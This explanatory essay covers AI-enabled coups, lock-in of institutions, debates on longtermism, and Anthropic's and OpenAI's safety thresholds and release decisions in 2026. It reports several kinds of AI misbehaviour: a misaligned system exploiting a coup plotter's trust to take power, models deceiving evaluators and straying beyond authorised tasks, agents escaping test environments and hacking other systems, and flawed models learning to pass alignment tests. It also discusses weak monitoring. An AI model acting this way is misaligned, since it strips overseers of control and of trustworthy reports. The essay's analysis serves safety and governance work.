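Exclusive access to the best AI is dangerous even if no army or ministry has deployed AI, because one group could be far better at strategy and hacking than everybody else. Rising training costs leave fewer competitors, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. An intelligence explosion could widen a small lead. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automated AI research. Access might also narrow inside the leading company, since it would no longer need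 many human researchers and its executives might hide what their best models could do.

Someone who used AI to seize power could easily lose control of it. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, points out that a plotter has to trust AI with the means of taking power and cannot easily have other people check it. This would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

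### Rules for armies, governments and companies

Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can give real help with a coup. They propose different rules for each kind of institution:

- Armies should spread control, so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Important orders should pass through several officials, and the systems should come from several independent developers.
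- Governments should not use AI for partisan purposes or to entrench the people in office. They should oversee the leading AI companies, share information with legislators from all major parties, and avoid merging AI development into one project unless other risks make it necessary.
- Companies should train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with hidden loyalties or with getting around security. They should log how staff use powerful models internally, give outside auditors access to training data, and build security that even the chief executive cannot bypass.

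Some of these rules conflict with other aims. Limiting a dangerous capability to a small group keeps it away from terrorists but makes that group more powerful. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and having several government bodies supervise weapons development.

It is also unclear how military AI should handle an illegal order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether systems that control dangerous weapons can allow for the kind of disobedience people are capable of. A system that always obeys is an ideal tool for a coup, but one that acts on its own judgement is hard to control. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may also disagree about what the law requires. The rule about spreading control avoids part of this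 difficulty, because a robot that needs approval from several officials does not have to understand the constitution, and any of those officials can refuse.

A determined leader could repeal some of the rules. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also expect that many would-be plotters would take an easy chance if they had one but would not work for years to create it. Even imperfect safeguards are therefore worth having, though they would do less against someone who already controlled the courts and the legislature.

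### When decisions become hard to reverse

On the gradual path, the important deployment decisions are about replacing people whose cooperation an institution still needs, such as tax inspectors, judges, police officers and the trainees who would succeed them. Utah's prescription pilot is easy to reverse because the state can end it and doctors still know how to treat acne, but a court system that had not trained a judge for twenty years would be much harder to restore. Reversal is also harder when the government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, or when it would put a country behind its rivals.

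Davidson thinks that much of the work on this problem can wait, because people will understand a gradual decline better once it has begun and will have better AI to help them respond, whereas a coup may leave no time to respond. Mohseni gives a reason not to wait too long. Any promise about how AI or its owners will treat people is the result of a bargain, and people will get better terms while they can still halt the transition. It seems sensible to leave the details until later but to decide early who may own AI, how governments will tax it and who commands it.

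Two deployment decisions stand out on the path to a coup. One is a company's decision to let AI build the next generation of AI with few people watching, because a hidden loyalty could spread through the same systems the company uses for testing. The other is an army's decision to put large numbers of autonomous weapons under a single chain of command. If a leader uses those weapons to take over, nobody else may be able to order their withdrawal.

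### Early signs

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income going to human labour, how many important business decisions AI makes, how much people rely on AI companions, and how large a role AI plays in lawmaking and security. Mohseni would also measure how much of the labour, chips and power AI needs still depends on people. Warning signs of a coup would include rules that put a leader's orders above the law, a growing gap between a company's internal and public models, and fewer people able to inspect the internal ones.

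By December 2026 there was little sign that governments or most employers could do without people. Unemployment was low, and even call centres had kept most of their staff. Workers in such an economy still have plenty of leverage.

AI companies are further along in replacing human labour. People still supervised the research that Claude led at Anthropic, but AI was quickly taking over the jobs of the employees best placed to notice if an AI system had a hidden loyalty.

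The evidence on exclusive access to the best AI is mixed. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that a company's best AI can be well ahead of what the public can see, though this is not a sign that anyone there is seeking political power. However, Anthropic let outsiders check, and models that anyone can download are not far behind the best public ones.

Some people are also already resisting AI. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and union demands for protection. He judges the protests too small to halt the spread of AI, but thinks they could grow if they merged with other grievances, such as anger about surveillance. Skilled professionals may also be better at organising than many of the workers whom earlier machines replaced, and for now their employers need them.

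## Whether an outcome could become permanent

A ruler who took over a country with an AI army would still have to stay in power. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire fell after about a century. Anyone who expects a coup, an AI takeover or an age of abundance to settle the long-run future has to explain why the result would not end as earlier regimes did.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is the most detailed treatment of lock-in. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given moment if its long-run form is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose that before a war, either of two constitutions might govern the world in the distant future, and that after the war one of them has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. By this definition, the war has locked in that constitution even if citizens remain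 free to repeal it, because they very probably won't. A definition that required change to be impossible would miss this case. The drawback of the paper's definition is that it treats a dictator's rash decree the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to objections.

### The arithmetic of persistence

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *T* years is

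(1 − *p*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*pT*)

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in a million.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost none | Almost none |
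| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

Nobody could establish such a low risk by observation alone, because the rule of thumb used above for Utah's prescriptions would require about three million years of rule without a collapse. Anyone who claims permanence therefore has to explain why regimes fall and why those causes would disappear.

A regime's risk of falling need not stay constant, however. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, describes leaders who are secure for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage carries a 10 per cent chance of failure, the regime has a 17 per cent chance of surviving 17 stages, which cover 1.3 million years. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and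 halves at each stage, the regime has an 81 per cent chance of never falling. In both cases the risk starts at about 1 per cent a year, so a regime that at first looks no safer than many past ones could become permanent if its risk fell fast enough.

### How an institution might last

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make a permanent institution feasible. They mostly leave open how likely anyone is to build one. Their path has four steps:

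- If AGI exists, people can store detailed values and instructions digitally and copy them without error.
- If people also know how to align AI, they can give every task the institution depends on to AI systems that follow those instructions.
- If the institution keeps checking these systems, they will stay faithful as they learn.
- If it has no strong rival, it can repair damage and prevent rebellion for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

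Writing preserves an author's words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with an institution's founders.

Error correction would keep the copies accurate. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing between checks, a majority vote among three copies gives a wrong result about three times in a million, and a vote among five copies about once in a hundred million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in many different places.

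Making sure that AI keeps following the instructions is harder. A system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values, especially if they are as entangled with its habits and intuitions as a person's are. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system for each difficult decision, or several copies that receive different briefings and then debate. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The institution could also reset its working systems often and have other systems supervise them.

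If an argument reliably changed the systems' values, the institution could keep it from reaching them. In an extreme case, it could stop philosophical inquiry or even technological development. This would make the institution very stable, but it might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

The institution would also have to prevent rebellion. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly as much computing power as a human brain, or more. An AI guard watching one person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At that rate, the guard would cost between $300 and $15,000 a year after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons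 of mass destruction or leave for unclaimed parts of space.

AI rulers would not age either, but this may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, evidently because most dictators fall for other reasons.

### Which premises are technical and which are political

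| Premise | Kind | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can store values without error | Technical | Strong, since the methods already exist |
| AI can follow those values faithfully | Technical | Unsolved |
| AI stays faithful as it learns | Technical | Plausible, but nobody has ruled out every source of drift |
| No rival can overthrow the institution | Political | No country or company has this position |
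| Those in power want something to be permanent | Political | Likely for some rulers, unclear for most |

The argument depends most on the institution having no rivals, because the proposed solutions to the technical problems require this. The institution can use slow, expensive and thoroughly tested AI only if nobody with faster AI can challenge it, and it can halt technological development only if it can make everyone else halt too. Equally matched rivals would each feel pressure to deploy systems they had not fully checked, which are the systems most likely to drift.

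Even the technical premises are far from true today. AI agents that break out of test environments can't yet be trusted to uphold a constitution. But MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage, so the lack of a dominant power today is weak evidence that none will emerge in the years after AGI.

He also describes how an outcome could last without a single dominant power. Two countries could build their automated armies to obey a treaty, provided each could verify how the other's AI worked. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that everyone kept what they had. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them, so a permanent stalemate would require defence to keep its advantage until nothing important remained to invent.

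A ruler might want lasting power for its own sake, but people with better intentions also have reasons to want lasting institutions. A democracy might fear that fascists would one day take over and lock in their own values. If AI caused decades' worth of upheaval in a few years, people might also need much more stable institutions to live out their lives in safety.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he considers lock-in a weak point of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since filled in much of the technical argument, though they say much less about the politics. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

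### Decisions that could set long-run conditions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that many decisions with lasting effects may soon arise in quick succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human institutions speed up far less. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

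One of these decisions is who may use the resources of space. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to build industry in space could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. Settling other stars might take little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun produces more energy in a minute than the minimum needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes, roughly one for each galaxy within reach, to 99 per cent of the speed of light. Their calculation leaves out the difficulty of building probes that still work after billions of years. If such probes did work, and star systems were easy to defend, the first settlers might keep those systems indefinitely.

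Another decision is how to treat digital minds, AI systems that may have experiences and interests of their own. Companies have a commercial reason to build AI companions that seem to have feelings, but also a reason to train AI to deny having any. If digital minds had no rights, people might create enormous numbers of them and treat them as badly as factory-farmed chickens. But giving every copy a vote would shift power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

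MacAskill and Moorhouse also include the concentration of power. Whoever held that power could decide the other questions, including how to allocate the stars and what laws to write for digital minds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept leaving some problems to aligned superintelligence, such as nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences, which will probably arrive late. Others may need attention sooner, because somebody could seize power with less capable AI and then control the superintelligence that might have corrected the outcome. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and the officials and chief executives in office at the crucial moment will often have got their jobs years earlier. Precedents can last, too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, when the last significant one would be almost 60 years old.

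The best reason to act early is that rivals have an incentive to share before they know who will win, while the winner has little incentive to share afterwards. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of winning the race to superintelligence. It should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. Its rival, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, has a similar reason to accept 80 per cent.

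However, the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard, and suggest that AI could help enforce them. But AI that can force a superpower to keep a promise could also keep people under a bad constitution.

### Whether the effects of present choices fade

These arguments matter for decisions today only if present choices have lasting effects that people can predict. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad doubts that most choices have such effects. He criticizes longtermism, the view that in a large class of decisions the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future.

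Thorstad's evidence includes studies of American bombing in Japan and Vietnam. Half a century later, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. They might have grown larger without the bombing, so their recovery alone doesn't show that the effect had gone. The comparison between areas is better evidence. Some effects do seem to last, such as lower social trust in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are rare and often disputed, and that most of the events behind them also had enormous effects at the time.

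Lasting effects can also be impossible to judge in advance. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. When people know this little, the possible good and bad effects largely cancel out in their estimates. Few studies check forecasts made even 20 or 30 years ahead, and Thorstad knows of none outside narrow scientific fields that check forecasts made centuries ahead.

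He concedes an exception for asteroid detection. Since the 1990s, American surveys have found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. If an impact could end humanity, finding these asteroids in time may be worth more for its long-term effects than for its short-term ones.

MacAskill replies that past change is a poor guide if its causes are about to disappear, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. He also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually, and if none did, aliens might still settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation lives here. Anyone who thinks that is worth influencing is already comparing the value of different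 civilisations, and so has less reason to dismiss other comparisons as hopeless.

Thorstad's evidence is most relevant to the period before lock-in. The influence of a choice made today only has to last until something makes its effects permanent, not through a million years of ordinary politics. If an influence has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each year, it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting until lock-in if that comes in 10 years, but only a 13 per cent chance if it comes in 200. The bombed cities are therefore weak evidence against lasting influence if AGI-based institutions are close, but much stronger evidence if they are far away or impossible.

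This reply doesn't solve the problem of prediction. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds their ideals into AI, but nobody in 1787 could have planned for that.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how later events can end the effect of an earlier action. Suppose a campaign wins a constitutional right. The campaign stops making a difference if a later government abolishes the right, or if a later campaign would have won it anyway. If the combined chance of such events is 1 per cent a year, the first campaign's effect lasts about 100 years on average, even if the country lasts much longer.

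Tarsney's conclusions are mixed. The case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views it depends on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. For example, suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that the yearly chance of cancellation is 1 per cent, but gives a 0.1 per cent chance to its being one in a million. The expected duration of the difference is

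0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,100 years

and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that they consider almost certainly false. It is reasonable to distrust such a result when nobody can tell if the 0.1 per cent should be a thousand times smaller.

### Changes of mind and outside shocks

Future people may also choose something else. A dictator might retire, or think about ethics and change his mind. Finnveden and colleagues accept that careful reflection might lead most people to similar values. If so, only institutions that refused to reflect could lock in very different values. MacAskill is less hopeful about dictators, who never have to listen to anyone who disagrees. He adds that rulers might be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems that made up most of the population, and eventually the preferences of children, so that hardly anyone would want a change.

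An outcome could become permanent without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could design their children to share their values might end that progress, even if they meant well.

Shocks are harder to rule out, because nobody can list them all. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation could survive most asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, which threaten people worldwide mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need. They worry more about cyberattacks, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised. Extra copies of a system would not help, because they would all share the same flaw and a majority vote among them would return the same wrong answer. A variety of systems would be safer against such attacks, but more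 likely to disagree about what the founders wanted.

### Arrangements that keep options open

Many of the same methods could protect an open society. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would let later generations correct the founders' mistakes, unlike a permanent state religion.

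An institution meant to stay open to change indefinitely would still have to make something permanent. If a majority can vote on anything, it can vote to abolish voting. If the chance of such an irreversible vote is 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of one within 1,000 years is 63 per cent. The institution would therefore have to ban that vote permanently and have enough force to uphold the ban, and whoever commanded that force could misuse it. MacAskill also warns that an agreement on a few minimal moral norms could gradually become much stricter.

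Temporary arrangements are easier to sustain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a ban on missions beyond the Solar System without broad international consent, which would give people time to decide how to share the stars. They also propose rules on space resources that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A ban has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 50 years if its yearly risk of failure is 1 per cent, and about a 95 per cent chance if the risk is 0.1 per cent. Treaties have lasted that long, but a single violation could defeat this ban, since nobody could catch a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light.

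Such proposals are at an early stage. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill says that his list of possible actions has not been deeply vetted.

A temporary arrangement also has to end on time, which is difficult if it gives somebody power. Suppose a government puts AI in charge of its army and mass surveillance for ten years, to get through a period when terrorists could build new weapons. The choice of who can end the arrangement may matter more than the decision to begin it. If the person who can end it also benefits from it, the ten years could become the first stage of MacAskill's escape velocity. A legislature or treaty partner would be a better choice, but only if it could still enforce its decision after ten years without an army of its own.

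## Company thresholds and release decisions in 2026

Some of the decisions these paths depend on have already come up. During 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress, a point at which the company's safety policy calls for extra precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model they could have sold. The companies made these choices themselves, mostly on evidence that few outsiders could see.

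### How a threshold leads to action

A safety policy lets a company decide how to handle a danger before it arrives, while precautions are still easy to promise. For example, a company might commit not to release any model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen until a filter blocks such requests. The ability to guide a beginner is the capability threshold. The company needs to test whether a model has reached it, for example by comparing beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a search engine. If it has, the company must build the filter before it can sell the model.

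Tests have lost their usefulness faster than the other parts. A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's own best tests of automated research were no longer informative either, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

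Governments can also set thresholds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away if AI can either complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Neither has clearly happened. METR's judgement of Mythos 5 is evidence against the first, but it is six months old. On the second, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, which is below half. But AI also does much of the work that people lead, so the answer depends on how much of that work counts as "substantially automated". Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. Planners who wait for this trigger also need the companies to report the figure, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a company may be reluctant to do so if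 its competitors don't.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

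The second route depends heavily on what counts as ordinary progress. Anthropic compares its pace with two baselines, the progress it would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. As an invented example, suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in the best stretch. A rise of 20 points a year is then double the average but only 1.7 times the best stretch, so it falls short of the threshold. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, but it compared the recent pace with the earlier period as a whole, not with its best stretch.

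The doubling route covers the danger that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the company had overlooked this danger.

Anthropic's position then changed several times in three months. The table draws on Zinner, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which compares the public and private versions of the August risk report.

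| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI speeds up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version | Central estimate just below 2, though more than 2 "seems plausible" |
| 26 October | Securities filing | The company might notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
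| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two rows are compatible, because the system card covers a single model and the amendment covers the company's overall rate of progress.

The August report described Anthropic's position on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the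 models had not crossed the threshold by July.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so nobody could have settled the question by measuring more carefully in July. But a reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when the company thought it might be above. The day after METR published its measurement of the acceleration, Cotra went further than METR and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

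Anthropic declared the threshold met based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A good reason to allow this is that a company waiting for proof may build its next generation of models before its precautions begin. METR's review came out nearly four months after 15 July, and in that time a company moving at twice its old pace would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress.

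The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. According to Zinner, the filing also leaves out which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when. The declaration would be easier to trust if it were purely an admission against the company's interest, but investors may see faster research as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as describing a business plan built on using AI to improve AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals.

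### What the crossing required

The threshold is an early warning, and crossing it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. According to Zinner, the policy sets out several plans for this stage:

- Anthropic will record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything".
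- It will carry out ambitious security research, and assess its models' alignment systematically by examining their internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
- It will try to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.
- It will describe its progress in risk reports, subject to external review.

The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The strongest consequences therefore apply only if competitors accept them too.

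In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". It promised further reports but did not announce a slower training schedule. Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed possible principles for legislation and wrote that the company had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. On 4 December its chief science officer published data that might help companies agree on limits. These are early moves towards a slower pace, but so far the declaration has changed Anthropic's publications and proposals more visibly than its speed of work.

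The plan to watch everything will work only if the monitoring is good, and METR had doubts about that in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

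This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. But its reasoning fits badly with what Anthropic announced three weeks later. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, a company that expects them to improve twice as fast should also expect to have half as long to find a better protection before this one is gone.

### Three release decisions

In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known software flaws into working attacks. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding new flaws.

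This supports the decision to restrict the model, since attackers benefit most from better exploits. It gives less reason to think that Project Glasswing achieved a lot, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, though an exploit can help them decide which repairs are urgent. Their gain also depends on how many flaws they repaired before attackers had a comparable tool.

They had about two months before Anthropic offered similar abilities to everyone. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). METR's test of Mythos 5, published the same day, focused on research ability and found a roughly ordinary improvement over earlier models, so it was little help in judging whether the safeguards against hackers would hold.

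If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a developer on the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview in about November. Anthropic could have used more of those seven months, but it relied on the safeguards instead. That let ordinary customers benefit sooner, provided the safeguards worked. In August, ai.rud.is reports, the company disclosed that a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, had left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological weapons that went unnoticed for eleven months. That was a different safeguard, but it shows that a company can base a release decision on protection it doesn't have.

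In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model itself behaved. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited at most about six weeks longer than planned.

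This is close to the situation in Carlsmith's argument, in which a system looks attractive to deploy but has goals its developers did not intend. Here the company responded to worrying test results with a six-week delay, despite strong competition. That is some evidence against Carlsmith's high-impact failure premise, though the delay was a fairly small sacrifice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

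The delay was worthwhile if OpenAI removed the cause of the bad behaviour. It was worth much less if further training only taught the model to pass. Suppose that a flawed model has a 20 per cent chance of getting through the tests. If a company keeps making new versions that still have the flaw, and each has the same independent chance, then the chance that at least one of the first three passes is

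1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent

After a failed test, a company should publish the new score and explain what it changed. It could also keep some tests from the people who train the model.

A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models can be released safely. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and even whether to train them. Withholding a model protects the public from malicious customers, but the model can still speed up AI research, and outsiders know less about it. For an intelligence explosion, the important date is therefore when a company lets its own researchers use a model, which may be months before any release.

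### Rivals and antitrust law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants companies to slow down enough to handle the present stage safely. Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the industry does.

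A company with a long lead could slow down alone and stay ahead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to do alignment research. The post argues that the lead will probably be less than a month. A delay like OpenAI's would use up a lead that short.

Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. With these commitments, Anthropic could still postpone one model for a few weeks, but stopping product improvements for a year while rivals continued would be much harder.

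An agreement among the companies would solve the problem of falling behind, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In the summer, people from several AI companies, including Amodei, asked for a controlled slowdown. Siegler's *What if Anthropic is Right?* (2026) notes that many people considered Anthropic's positions self-serving. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

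The suit gives every company's lawyers a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that such talks are illegal. In November the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could specify which information companies may safely share.

Each company could also adopt the same limit separately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in November, and Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pachocki suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to go beyond a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Separate promises might carry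 less legal risk than a joint agreement.

Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but said loss has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became much better at AI research. Limits would probably also have to include a direct measure of research ability, which companies have been more secretive about.

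### European powers and access to evidence

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. For a company that believes it is racing to build superintelligence, losing European customers is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

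The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, European regulators will have much more influence over what companies sell than over how they use their best models internally.

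Evaluators lack a regulator's powers, so they see what companies choose to show them. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it on five tasks, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could veto publication of the October misalignment review, though it made no redactions.

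METR had far better access when it measured the acceleration, but it did not test the unreleased models itself and could not publish most of its best evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable concern about publication, but it doesn't explain why a regulator or legislature should not see the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

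Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a special share in the company, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

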